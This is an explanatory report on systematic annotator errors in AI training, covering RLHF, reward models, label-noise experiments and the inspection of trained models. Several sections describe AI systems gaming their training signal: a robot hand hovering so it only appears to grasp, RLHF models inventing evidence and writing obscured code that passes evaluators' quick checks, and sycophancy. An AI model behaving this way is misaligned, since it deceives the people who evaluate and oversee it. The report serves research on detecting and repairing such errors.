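# Finding Systematic Errors in Human Supervision: Inspecting Trained Models and Repairing Training Data

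## What is a systematic error in human supervision, and why does averaging not remove it?

Developers train many AI models on human judgements. People called annotators label images, grade answers or choose the better of two responses, and a model learns to predict their judgements. Annotators make mistakes. A random error is independent from one judgement to the next, so averaging many judgements shrinks it. A systematic error recurs whenever some property of the input is present, so averaging preserves it. Researchers have tried to remedy systematic errors by inspecting the trained model for traces of them and by repairing the labels before training.

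A well-known early example appears in *Learning from human preferences* (OpenAI, 2017), which describes a training method in which a person repeatedly watches two short clips of a machine's behaviour and chooses the one closer to the goal. One robot was supposed to grasp objects, but it learned to hover with its hand in the camera's line of sight so that it only appeared to grasp them. The annotators saw a flat image with few depth cues, in which a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. Even attentive annotators would all make the same mistake on every clip shot from that angle. OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene so that annotators could judge distance.

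### From comparisons to a reward

A label is the recorded answer to a question about an input, such as "cat" for a photograph. The ground truth is the label the developers would accept as correct if they had full information. For open-ended tasks such as conversation, people find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so language model developers collect preference data. Each record shows which of two responses to a prompt an annotator chose.

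*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements on chatbot answers. The question was whether the chatbot knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change and advised checking a recent source. The annotator preferred the Ramaphosa answer, which was correct but also longer and more cautious. The comparison records the choice but not the reason for it.

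A reward model turns such records into scores. It is often a language model whose output layer developers have replaced, so that it produces a single number r for each response, and training adjusts it until the numbers predict annotators' choices. The usual link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give each response a 50% chance of being chosen. A gap of 0.85 gives the higher-scored response a 70% chance, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%. Training fits the scores to annotators' choices, so if they pick A over B in 70% of comparisons, the best-fitting gap is 0.85, regardless of why they pick A.

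The formula treats disagreement as chance variation around one stable scale of quality. *Lecture 8* of the RLHF Book's online course lists ways in which real preferences break that assumption: they drift, depend on framing, can be circular, and have many dimensions that the model reduces to one number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) allows for mistakes by assuming a 10% chance that an annotator answers at random. This implies a wrong choice 5% of the time even when the difference between clips is obvious. The assumed chance is the same for every clip and does not rise when a hand blocks the view, so training treats the annotators' verdicts on those clips as evidence about grasping.

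Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for straying too far from the model's earlier behaviour. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the idealised solution to this problem, in which the new probability of a response is its old probability multiplied by e^(βr) and rescaled. Here r is the response's reward, and β sets how strongly training favours reward over staying close to the earlier model. A reward gap of 0.85 multiplies the odds of the higher-scored response by 2.3 when β is 1 and by about 69 when β is 5, so a moderate bias in the labels can become the model's normal behaviour.

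### What averaging removes

Suppose nine annotators judge the same pairs independently and each is right 70% of the time. The majority is right whenever at least five of them are, which happens about 90% of the time. Because the annotators mostly make mistakes on different pairs, the correct votes usually outnumber the wrong ones.

Suppose an input misleads people, as the clip of the hovering hand does, and each annotator is right only 30% of the time. By the same calculation, the majority of nine annotators is right about 10% of the time, so their vote is less reliable than one annotator's label. The table shows an imaginary dataset in which one input in ten is misleading in this way.

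| Annotators per input | Majority correct on ordinary inputs | Majority correct on misleading inputs | Wrong labels overall | Share of wrong labels that fall on misleading inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 34% | 21% |
| 9 | 90% | 10% | 18% | 50% |
| 25 | 98% | 2% | 11% | 86% |

Adding annotators improves the dataset's overall accuracy, but a growing share of the remaining errors are systematic. A developer who tracks only overall accuracy would not notice this. Vote counts do not reveal these errors either, because a six-to-three split is as common on misleading inputs, where the majority is wrong, as on ordinary ones.

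The vote fails in this example even though the annotators never influenced one another. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) distinguishes persistent bias from correlation between annotators. Its specific concern, that stressful working conditions shift what annotators reward, is still a hypothesis, but the reasoning applies to any source of error. Averaging weakens shifts that are independent and centred on a stable preference, because they act as extra noise, but it does not remove shifts that persist in one direction, even when the annotators are independent. Correlation is a separate problem because it reduces the effective number of independent opinions. If the errors of any two annotators have a correlation of 0.2, averaging nine annotators is about as precise as averaging three or four independent ones.

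### Four kinds of error

Disagreement between annotators is not always error. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement as noise when it comes from inattention or unclear guidelines, and as signal when the task depends on annotators' own beliefs and experience. When different answers suit different people, there may be no single correct label.

Independent slips are errors with no recurring cause, such as a misclick, a lapse of attention, or a random choice between two answers the annotator barely read. Single judgements can be very unsteady. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), the median annotator in the PRISM preference dataset gave conflicting scores, at least 15 points apart, on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they had scored. In PluriHarms, another preference dataset, the figure was roughly a third.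 Some of those gaps may reflect real differences between the prompts, and slips may not explain all the rest.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that longer answers can look more helpful, though what one user values as detail another finds too verbose. An annotator's habits recur across their labels, so one who habitually rewards length when the instructions ask for accuracy will keep mislabeling the same sort of pair. Opposite habits tend to cancel when many people judge each pair, but not when one person labels a large part of the data or when the habit is common. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) reports that annotators who met responses in sequence were strongly biased towards the more recent one, in both text and audio. Shuffling the order helps because it stops this bias from lining up with any property of the responses, so the error then behaves like a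 random one.

Confusion between particular classes means that one label regularly replaces another. Christiano and colleagues let annotators mark two clips as equally good, which pulled their scores together, or as impossible to compare, which dropped the pair from the data. An annotator who chose "equally good" whenever the view was blocked would have trained the reward model to give hovering and grasping the same score. Software can introduce the same confusion. *Same Words, Different Judgments* warns that if developers use text responses to set the cut-off for converting graded scores into binary choices, that cut-off may turn real preferences between audio responses into ties or reverse them.

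A shared bias is a systematic error that most annotators make in the same direction. The usual example in preference data is favoring sycophantic responses, which affirm what the user already believes even when it is wrong. People like being agreed with, and participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic responses about 9% higher in quality. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging system, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

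Those participants were not producing training data, and the effect is less consistent in preference data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each response in three datasets validated the user's claims. It then calculated a margin, which is the share of comparisons in which the chosen response was the more agreeable one minus the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The margin was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, which crowdworkers labelled, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws annotators from five countries. Much of that is harmless, since agreeing with a true claim is right, so false claims are better evidence of bias. When users said something invalid about a moral or interpersonal matter, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot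 Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. It is therefore too broad to say that annotators reward flattery, because the bias is triggered by something in the input and also depends on who the annotators are and what the developers ask of them.

### Why a faithful learner picks the error up

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known statement of the problem in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. In item 20, he argues that human annotators make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". The best predictor of their answers therefore predicts the errors too, so a model that learns faithfully from human feedback learns a distorted description of what people want. He adds that perfectly maximising the rewards people assign would kill them.

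A model can lower its training loss by learning to predict systematic errors. The loss on each label is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that label. Take the misleading inputs from the table, where annotators are right 30% of the time. A model that expects annotators to be right 70% of the time on every input has an average loss of 0.95 on these inputs. A model that has learned the rule "when the hand covers the object, annotators see a grasp" has an average loss of 0.61. Learning independent slips doesn't lower the loss on new data, because nothing in the input predicts them. One short rule that covers thousands of labels is also easier to learn than thousands of unrelated exceptions. Experiments are needed to determine how closely real networks follow this ideal.

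Whether a learned error leads to catastrophe is much more contested. In a 2023 dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre asked the alignment researcher John Wentworth why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be fatal. Wentworth replied that "bias" is a misleading word because it suggests the data are nearly right. In Wentworth's view, an approximation is fine if it is roughly right everywhere, but human ratings are wildly wrong in many situations. One of the milder examples is a day at a theme park, where people spend 95% of their time in queues but the queues make up perhaps 30% of what they remember.

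Wentworth then distinguished two things a capable model might represent: what makes people happy, and what makes people give high ratings. When the two differ during training, pursuing ratings earns more reward, so training favours it. Tyre was not wholly convinced, because a model might acquire simple aims, such as not hurting people, long before it could represent the rating process in any detail, and some of those aims might last. Enough varied examples might also specify every aspect of happiness that matters. Wentworth conceded that item 20 alone does not rule out a good result from training on labelled examples of happy people. The item describes what follows if a system optimises hard for the ratings, and leaves open whether training produces such a system. Tyre finally accepted the argument as a good guess about very capable systems, but expected the real ones to be strange in ways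 that neither of them had predicted.

The modest half of Yudkowsky's claim is enough to suggest a method. If an error is regular enough for a model to learn, a person may also be able to find it in the model. The error is scattered across thousands of labels that each look reasonable, but in the reward model it appears as a consistent difference in scores. Shapira and colleagues call such a difference "a statistical footprint of the feedback distribution". They give a simple test for sycophancy, which uses prompts where the user states something false and compares the average reward for responses that agree with the average reward for responses that correct the user.

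### Two approaches

One approach is to train a model on the flawed judgements and inspect it. An investigator can search for a learned representative, an input that the model treats as the best example of a class or of a good response, and check whether it looks like what the developers wanted. In the robot example, the investigator would look for the highest-scoring clip and find a hovering hand. An investigator can also look for features, which are properties of the input that the model represents internally and that can affect its output. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that helps with this by rewriting the model's internal numbers as a few active features, each of which people then try to name. Other methods need only the scores. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (2026), a language model reads sampled responses with their rewards and proposes possible biases,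 the researchers measure how strongly the reward model exhibits each one, and a language model then proposes variations. *SEAL*, by Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, introduces a measure called feature imprint to capture which features a reward model has learned from its preference data. All these methods aim to find spurious features, which predict the training labels but are not what the labels were meant to measure. Length in the South African example might be one. To decide that a feature is spurious, the investigator still needs some idea of the ground truth.

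The other approach repairs the data before the final training run. An annotator-error model is a statistical model of how the recorded label depends on the true label, the annotator and sometimes the input. The 10% allowance for random answers is about the simplest such model. Richer versions give each annotator a separate error rate, or estimate how often people mistake one class for another, and then infer the probable true labels from the recorded ones. Data cleaning finds suspect individual labels and removes, corrects or down-weights them. Both methods need evidence that distinguishes wrong labels from right ones, such as disagreement between annotators, a small set of expert-checked labels, or a conflict with similar examples. Disagreement can reveal a problem without showing which label is right. When nine annotators split six to three over the hovering hand and the three are right,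 a method that trusts the majority will replace the correct labels with wrong ones.

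## Does a trained model average out annotators' errors or learn them?

Inspecting a model for its annotators' errors makes sense only if the model has learned them, and repairing labels is worthwhile only if those errors would otherwise do harm. One well-known set of experiments seems to undercut both approaches, because networks trained on data in which nearly every label was wrong still gave mostly right answers.

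### Learning from mostly wrong labels

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on correctly labelled image datasets, adding up to 100 randomly labelled examples for each original image. This added noise without reducing the amount of correctly labelled data. Earlier studies had replaced correct labels with wrong ones, which mixes the harm of noise with the harm of having less good data. Rolnick and colleagues found that losing correct labels does more damage than adding wrong ones.

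The easiest dataset was MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. With 100 random labels for every correct one, about 11 labels in 101 were right, because a tenth of the random labels matched the true digit by chance. Each wrong digit had about 10 in 101. A small convolutional network, a standard design for images, still classified 91% of clean test images correctly, while a perceptron, the simplest kind of network, classified 40% correctly. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories of small photographs, a much deeper network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels per correct one. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories, a network's top five predictions included the right category 70% of the time with five random labels per correct one.

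Training on a mix of correct and random labels works like a vote among annotators. Each label pushes the network towards predicting that label, and the pushes from random labels roughly cancel, leaving the effect of the small surplus of correct labels. This takes a lot of data. To reach 90% on MNIST, the network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were fifty.

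Random labels are the easy case, so Rolnick and colleagues also biased the noise towards particular classes. They kept the ratio at 20 noisy labels per correct one and made one wrong digit more common than the other wrong digits. The bias ranged from none, where the noise was uniform, to the point where the favoured wrong digit was as common as the correct one. In separate versions, they favoured digits that the network easily confused with the correct one, digits it rarely confused with it, and digits picked at random. In all three, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until the favoured wrong label was almost as common as the correct one.

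Two features of this design limit what we can infer from it about annotators. First, the correct label was always at least as common as any wrong one. Second, the wrong label depended only on the true class, so a smudged 1 was no more likely than a clear 1 to be labeled 7. The error with the robot hand that seemed to grasp an object fits neither condition, because most annotators would have made it and it appeared when the hand blocked the view.

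### A proof for symmetric noise

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, later proved that learning can survive uniform noise. Suppose there are K classes, each label is wrong with probability α, and every wrong class is equally likely. Let p be the probability that an input truly belongs to some class and q the probability that its recorded label names that class. Then:

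q = α/(K − 1) + (1 − α − α/(K − 1)) × p

The noise multiplies every class's probability by the same factor and adds the same constant to each. If the factor is positive, the class with the largest p also has the largest q, so a network that has learned the noisy frequencies perfectly gives the same top answer as one that has learned the true ones. The factor is positive when α, the fraction of wrong labels, is below (K − 1)/K, which is 90% with ten classes and 50% with two.

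The guarantee holds only as the amount of data approaches infinity, and only for a learner whose estimates converge on the real label frequencies. Some neural networks converge this way under particular training set-ups. Priebe and colleagues did not enforce this convergence in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but accuracy still declined very slowly until the noise neared the theoretical limit.

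The proof relies mainly on the assumption that annotators mislabel each class at the same rate. Suppose they instead mislabel 10% of class A and 30% of class B, and an input has a 60% chance of being B given its features. The chance that its label says B is 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 46%, so the best predictor of the labels chooses A even though B is more likely. Priebe and colleagues cite an older result that error rates this uneven can double the error of the best possible classifier. The extra mistakes fall on ambiguous inputs, since a clear case of B still gets the label B 70% of the time. Comparisons between two competent chatbot responses are often ambiguous, so a modest asymmetry in annotators' errors can change which response the model rates higher.

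### The dispute over what the experiments show

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a 2024 LessWrong post by Zack M. Davis, brought the label-noise results into the argument about human feedback. The post is a dialogue between Simplicia, who is hopeful about current training methods, and Doomimir, who expects AI to kill everyone. Simplicia asks why biased ratings should be fatal when networks can learn despite twenty noisy labels for every correct one. In the comments, John Wentworth answered with item 20 of Yudkowsky's list, the claim that the best predictor of human ratings also predicts the errors in them. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, replied by citing Rolnick and colleagues and concluded that the problem is not "an obvious lethality".

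Wentworth thought the experiments, if anything, fitted item 20. In the biased-noise runs, the correct label was always at least as common as any other. When the favoured wrong label became as common as the correct one, accuracy dropped from near 90% to about 50%, as one would expect from a network choosing between two equally common labels. Item 20 concerns cases in which the label people most often give is wrong, and by the same logic the network should then give the wrong answer. Turner countered that mislabelling a class often, though less than half the time, is also a regular and easily described error. Turner read item 20 as predicting that accuracy would fall as such errors became more common, but accuracy had barely changed.

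Wentworth's reply was about how the experimenters read the network's output. Suppose annotators label 20% of images of the digit 1 as 7. A classifier outputs a probability for every digit, and training rewards it for matching the frequencies in the data, so on a typical image of a 1 it should put about 80% on 1 and 20% on 7. Its average loss is then 0.50. A network that had not learned the error and put 99% on 1 and 1% on 7 would have a loss of 0.93. Accuracy counts only the top answer, which is 1 in both cases, so it doesn't show that the first network has learned the error.

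The error is still visible in the network's probabilities, however. If the 20% of wrong labels had been random, the network would have spread that probability over the nine other digits, at about 2% each. A concentration on 7 suggests a systematic confusion. Confident learning, a data-cleaning method, uses the same probabilities to flag suspect labels. A system that samples its answer from the probabilities, as language models usually do, would also repeat the error and call one in five of these images a 7.

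A later reply in the thread objected that measured accuracy fell faster than this account predicts. If only the top answer matters, accuracy should stay flat as long as the correct label is the most common, but both accuracy and top-five accuracy declined steadily as the noise grew. The most likely reason is a shortage of data. The account describes a network that has learned the label frequencies exactly, and Rolnick and colleagues found that noisier data needs more correct labels to reach the same accuracy. The 20% figure is therefore a prediction about an ideal learner. Rolnick and colleagues' accuracy curves cannot confirm it because they do not show how much probability the networks gave to each wrong digit.

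Real networks also depart from the ideal by memorising individual training examples. Priebe and colleagues describe how correctly labelled examples dominate early training, while wrongly labelled ones can dominate later as the network fits them one by one. A network that has memorised a 1 mislabelled as a 7 will put nearly all its probability on 7 for that image. An investigator who wants to see the general pattern should therefore look at the probabilities for images outside the training set.

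Another commenter used decks of cards to show why it isn't enough for most labels to be correct overall. In the example, every card in a deck should read 0, but a third have been swapped for 1s. If the swaps are random, the best prediction is always 0, which is correct for every card in the original deck. If every third card is swapped, a predictor that can count will predict 1 for those cards and be wrong, even though two thirds of the deck is still correct. A predictor avoids learning the errors if most labels are correct within every group of inputs it can tell apart, and a more capable model can tell more groups apart.

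### Why a correct majority does not protect a reward model

Taking only a classifier's top answer gives some protection against annotators' errors. Developers use a reward model's scores directly, so any bias in annotators' choices, however small, remains in the scores.

Suppose two responses are equally good and annotators choose the longer one 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the reward gap d must satisfy σ(d) = 0.6, so the reward model learns a bonus for length of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Any win rate other than 50% leaves some gap, so even a slight bias is learned.

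Annotators can show this bias and still be right most of the time. Suppose the shorter response is better by 1.0 on the reward scale. Without the bias, 73% of annotators would choose it. The bias shrinks the gap to 0.59, so 64% choose it. A developer who checked the majority vote on such pairs would find every verdict correct. A reward model that fitted the votes perfectly would agree with all of those verdicts and still include the full bonus.

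During RLHF, the language model can then get the bonus on every response. The reward model is trained only to rank the pairs it is given, whereas the language model generates its own responses and is trained to make them score well. The table uses the idealised solution that Shapira and colleagues analysed, in which RLHF multiplies a response's odds by e^(βr). It assumes that long and short responses are equally good and that the model wrote them equally often before RLHF.

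| How often annotators choose the longer response | Bonus for length | Long responses after RLHF, β = 5 | Long responses after RLHF, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 55% | 60% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 73% | 88% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 88% | 98% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 99% | over 99.9% |

Extra length does little harm when the responses are equally good. But when the shorter response is better by less than 0.41, the longer one now outscores it. The harm grows if the reward model has learned a slope instead of a single step. If each doubling of length adds 0.41, three doublings add 1.22, which is enough to outweigh the quality gap of 1.0 in the example above. Few annotators may have compared responses that long.

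### Answering truthfully or predicting the annotator

A bonus for length is a crude rule about annotators, but a capable model might learn a much more detailed one. Paul Christiano, first author of the 2017 paper on learning from comparisons, compared two imaginary systems that label videos in a 2015 essay, *Two Kinds of Generalization*, which Davis discusses in the comments on the dialogue. One system works out what is in the video and matches it to a description, roughly as a person does. The other predicts which label a person would assign. They give the same answers on ordinary videos. Their answers can differ on a video that shows only the text "I'll give you $100 if you classify this as an apple", because a person might take the money, in which case the second system would predict "apple".

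Christiano later applied the contrast to a model that answers questions about the future from video of the recent past. The truthful version and the version that predicts annotators' answers both need a detailed picture of the world. The truthful version also needs a way to translate that picture into language. The predictive version needs to find the people who produce the training labels in that picture and report what they would say. If someone is blackmailing Alice and the annotators would not notice, only the truthful version mentions the blackmail when asked.

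Training might favour the predictive version for two reasons. First, it may be simpler, because a model that already represents how people behave needs nothing extra to represent how they use language, while the truthful version has to store rules of translation separately. Second, it fits the data better, because it also predicts annotators' mistakes. With enough mistaken labels, training will favour it however strong the learner's initial bias towards the truthful version.

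In one remedy Christiano proposed, developers would find questions that ordinary annotators get wrong and relabel them through a slower, more careful process, with more footage, more people and help from other models. A predictor of ordinary annotators would then fail on those questions, but a predictor of the careful process would still fit all the data. In Christiano's illustration, the careful process is harder to predict than ordinary annotators, but its predictor is still much simpler to specify than the truthful version, so better labels alone would not make training favour the truthful version. The plan therefore also changes the training method, so that the truthful version's translation rules offset their own complexity by narrowing down how the people in the model's picture of the world could use language. Christiano called the plan's assumptions somewhat heroic, and did not know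 whether the whole problem was a minor special case or one of the core difficulties of alignment.

Davis and Wentworth disagreed about which version describes current language models. Davis argued that they get most of their abilities from predicting internet text, and that RLHF only adjusts them slightly, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The hovering robot hand came from reinforcement learning with no such starting point. Davis expected some sycophancy but had seen nothing like a model spontaneously offering annotators bribes. Wentworth, writing in Doomimir's voice and disowning some of the harshness, replied that bribes and threats are poor ways to get high ratings and that misleading people works better. A model could repeat a falsehood that its annotators believe, or cite sources that nobody has time to check. What it had learned about people from internet text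 would make such tricks easier to learn. Wentworth's evidence that larger models exploit annotators' mistakes more was anecdotal, and Davis asked for details.

### Strong models with weak supervisors

This question is hard to settle partly because most experiments judge a model with the same kind of human ratings that trained it. Davis cited a 2020 experiment by Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a language model to summarise text. As the model drifted further from its starting point, its reward kept rising, while people's preference for its summaries rose and then fell. Wentworth pointed out that if people share a blind spot, a summary that exploits it counts as an improvement in this test. A better test needs a judge who knows more than the supervisor.

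*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns et al., 2023) used a small model in place of the human annotator. The models came from the GPT-4 family and differed in training compute by a factor of up to ten million. The researchers trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one, then scored the strong model against ground-truth labels that were not used to train it. They did this for standard language tasks, chess puzzles and the comparisons used to train ChatGPT's reward model.

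Their main measure was the share of the performance gap recovered. If the supervisor is 60% accurate, the student 75%, and the same student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half the gap. EleutherAI's *weak to strong* explains that a student that imitated its supervisor perfectly, including its errors, would score zero. Students consistently beat their supervisors, so they did not simply copy them, but they fell well short of what they would have achieved with correct labels. According to BlueDot Impact's *what is weak to strong generalisation*, students recovered just over half the gap on some language tasks, almost none on chess with very weak supervisors, and never more than 20% on reward modelling, the task most relevant to RLHF.

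Turner and Wentworth interpreted these results in opposite ways. Turner stressed that larger students agreed less often with their supervisor's mistakes. Wentworth made a rough estimate from the paper's graphs for the language tasks and concluded that most of the student's errors were copied from the supervisor. In this estimate, the supervisor was right on about 60% of questions, and the student disagreed with it on a tenth of those, so it made errors of its own on 6% of all questions. The supervisor was wrong on the other 40%, and the student agreed with it on about 70% of those, so it copied errors on another 28% of all questions.

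Another commenter pointed out that some questions are hard for both models, so a student trained on correct labels would get some of them wrong in the same way. The 28% estimate therefore includes errors the student would have made anyway, and is at most an upper limit on copying. The same commenter thought the best reason for concern was a finding in an appendix to the paper that students copied their supervisor's errors heavily when those errors were easy to predict. Annotators' shared biases are errors of that kind. A small model's mistakes on chess puzzles are probably harder to predict, so the headline results may understate how often students would copy human supervisors' errors.

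The amount of training also matters. EleutherAI notes that in some of the experiments the student's accuracy on the ground truth started to fall before training ended, as it overfit to the supervisor. Burns and colleagues counteracted this copying by adding a loss term that helps the student stay confident in its own predictions when they differ from the weak labels. This helps only if the student's prediction is better than the label, and it would also help preserve the student's own mistakes. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), Shi, Cheng and colleagues used models newer than those of 2023 and still found that strong models overfit significantly to weak supervision, which they attributed to the models' capacity to fit wrong labels.

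### Does RLHF make wrong answers more convincing?

Weak-to-strong experiments replace the human with a small model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used real people and a fuller version of RLHF. In one task, from the QuALITY dataset, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, from the APPS dataset, it wrote a program to solve a given problem. The researchers could check correctness on both tasks without relying on the human evaluators.

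On the question-answering task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people test a program with two or three simple cases, so they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests. This reward imitated human judgement fairly well, with a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, compared with 0.63 between evaluators.

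The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after RLHF, without telling them which was which. Readers had three minutes per answer and programmers had ten. The answers were barely more correct after RLHF, but evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up. Evaluators also missed more errors. When RLHF used a task-specific reward model, readers accepted 41% of the wrong answers from before training and 65% of those from after it. With a general reward model, the share rose from 47% to 70%. For programs, it rose by 18 percentage points.

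The trained models gave wrong answers that could pass a quick check. On the reading task, they invented or selected supporting evidence and built consistent arguments for false conclusions. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and that passed evaluators' own tests but failed others. The researchers also inspected the models with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers. It did no better than chance at detecting these wrong answers, although it had been almost perfect at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

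*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) undermines much of the study's apparently direct evidence that RLHF turns annotators' weaknesses into a model's habits. Chandna and colleagues went through the code and found that it cut each story to under 500 tokens (word fragments) before showing it to the language model, which could have read about eight times as much. GPT-4o, asked to check, judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to settle the question. The reward models never saw the story at all. The language model could therefore seldom learn the right answer, and the reward model could not recognise it, so a persuasive argument was nearly the only thing left to reward. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original set-up, the trained model chose the same option, either A or B,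 about 98% of the time.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and had that model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during RLHF, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original run. They reran only the reading task with the general reward model, and did not repeat the tests with human evaluators. About a third of the programming problem descriptions had also been cut short, but they did not test how much this affected the results.

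Wen and colleagues defended the design in a reply published with the forum version of the critique. They said that widely used training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that they had withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to read long documents. The second point is partly reasonable, since an annotator who cannot check an answer is much like one who cannot see behind the robot's hand. But the original paper presented its set-up as ordinary RLHF and did not mention that the reward model was not given the story. Their evaluators did become easier to mislead. The critique disputes only the cause, and therefore whether the result applies to RLHF in which the reward model can check the answer.

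Another run makes even the narrower reading uncertain. Chandna and colleagues kept the newer model but shortened the stories and again hid them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. Using a reward model that could not check the answers was enough to stop the model learning the task, but it did not reproduce the decline in the original set-up.

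## What do the inputs a model scores highest reveal about its training data?

If a reward model has learned its annotators' errors, some of those errors should show in the responses it scores highest. The most direct way to inspect a model is to find the inputs it scores highest and look for anything that should not be there. Researchers first did this with image classifiers, whose mistakes are easy to see.

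### Fingers as evidence for a fish

Google Research's *Inceptionism* (2015) used image classifiers to generate pictures of the classes each had learned. One network's pictures of dumbbells all included a weightlifter's muscular arm, perhaps because every dumbbell in the training photographs had an arm holding it.

*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) provides the best-known example. Its classifier calculates how strongly each small patch of a photograph, at most 33 pixels wide, supports each class, then averages over the patches to reach its answer. Nothing else affects the result, so the highest-scoring patches for a class are the network's strongest evidence for it. For the tench, a large fish, these patches often showed human fingers against a greenish background. Brendel and Bethge checked the tench photographs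 and found that most showed someone holding the fish up like a trophy.

Patches that scored highest for a class but came from photographs of something else help to predict the network's mistakes. For example, the network recognised book jackets mainly by the text on the cover, and so confused them with T-shirts and websites. The problem also affected standard networks, which became less confident when the patches this network relied on were hidden, though deeper networks were less affected.

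A photograph of an angler holding a tench is correctly labelled "tench", so a method that looks only for wrong labels would find nothing to correct. The flaw is in the choice of examples, which made fingers a good predictor of the label. A post on the blog AI Weirdness describes pictures from BigGAN, an image generator trained on the same dataset. The pictures of tench showed men with far too many fingers holding something green and speckled. Inspection can also reveal signs of wrong labels. BigGAN's pictures of "football helmets" included people with bare heads and a few apparent baseball helmets, which may mean that some of the training photographs were wrongly labelled. Finding the cause requires checking the training data.

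*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) describes a more systematic version. For each important feature of a class, a person looks at the five images that activate it most, along with heatmaps of the regions that activate it, and decides whether the feature is part of the object or spurious. This works well for fish because almost anyone can see that fingers are not part of a fish, but it is harder to say which properties belong to a good answer.

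### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model gives a score to any response, so if the responses are short enough, a computer can score them all. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this for ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Nine of them came from the top twenty of RewardBench, a public ranking. The prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a response. Each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens, made up of words, word fragments, emoji and scraps of computer code.

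The highest-scoring answers were mostly unsurprising. One small model put "love", "wonder" and "hope" near the top, and another from the same developer put "freedom" first. The lowest-scoring answers were more revealing. The first model's were slurs and words for violence, and the second's were mostly fragments of code, but both lists also included ordinary names for groups of people. The second model scored "homosexuals" below "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suspect that such words appear mainly in the unsafe or rejected responses in the training data, so the models learned to give the words themselves low scores. They could not check this because developers document their training data poorly.

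A low score here is not necessarily a mistake, since few people would name any group as the greatest thing ever. Christian and colleagues therefore compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website where 12,515 volunteers had chosen between pairs of Wikipedia topics 1.8 million times. Among more than 7,000 topics, the volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. The volunteers are not a representative sample, and they saw pictures that the models did not, but these factors are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Overall, the models' rankings resembled one another much more than they resembled the volunteers'. The average rank correlation was 0.55 between two models and 0.29 between a model and the volunteers.

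The complete ranking also showed that common words tended to score higher than rare ones, a bias that nobody would notice in a handful of examples. After Christian and colleagues controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained in five of the ten models when the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever and in eight when it asked for the worst. They suspect that the bias comes from the language models that developers build reward models from. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) later found that reward models' values differ depending on the language model they started from, so an odd score need not come from the annotators.

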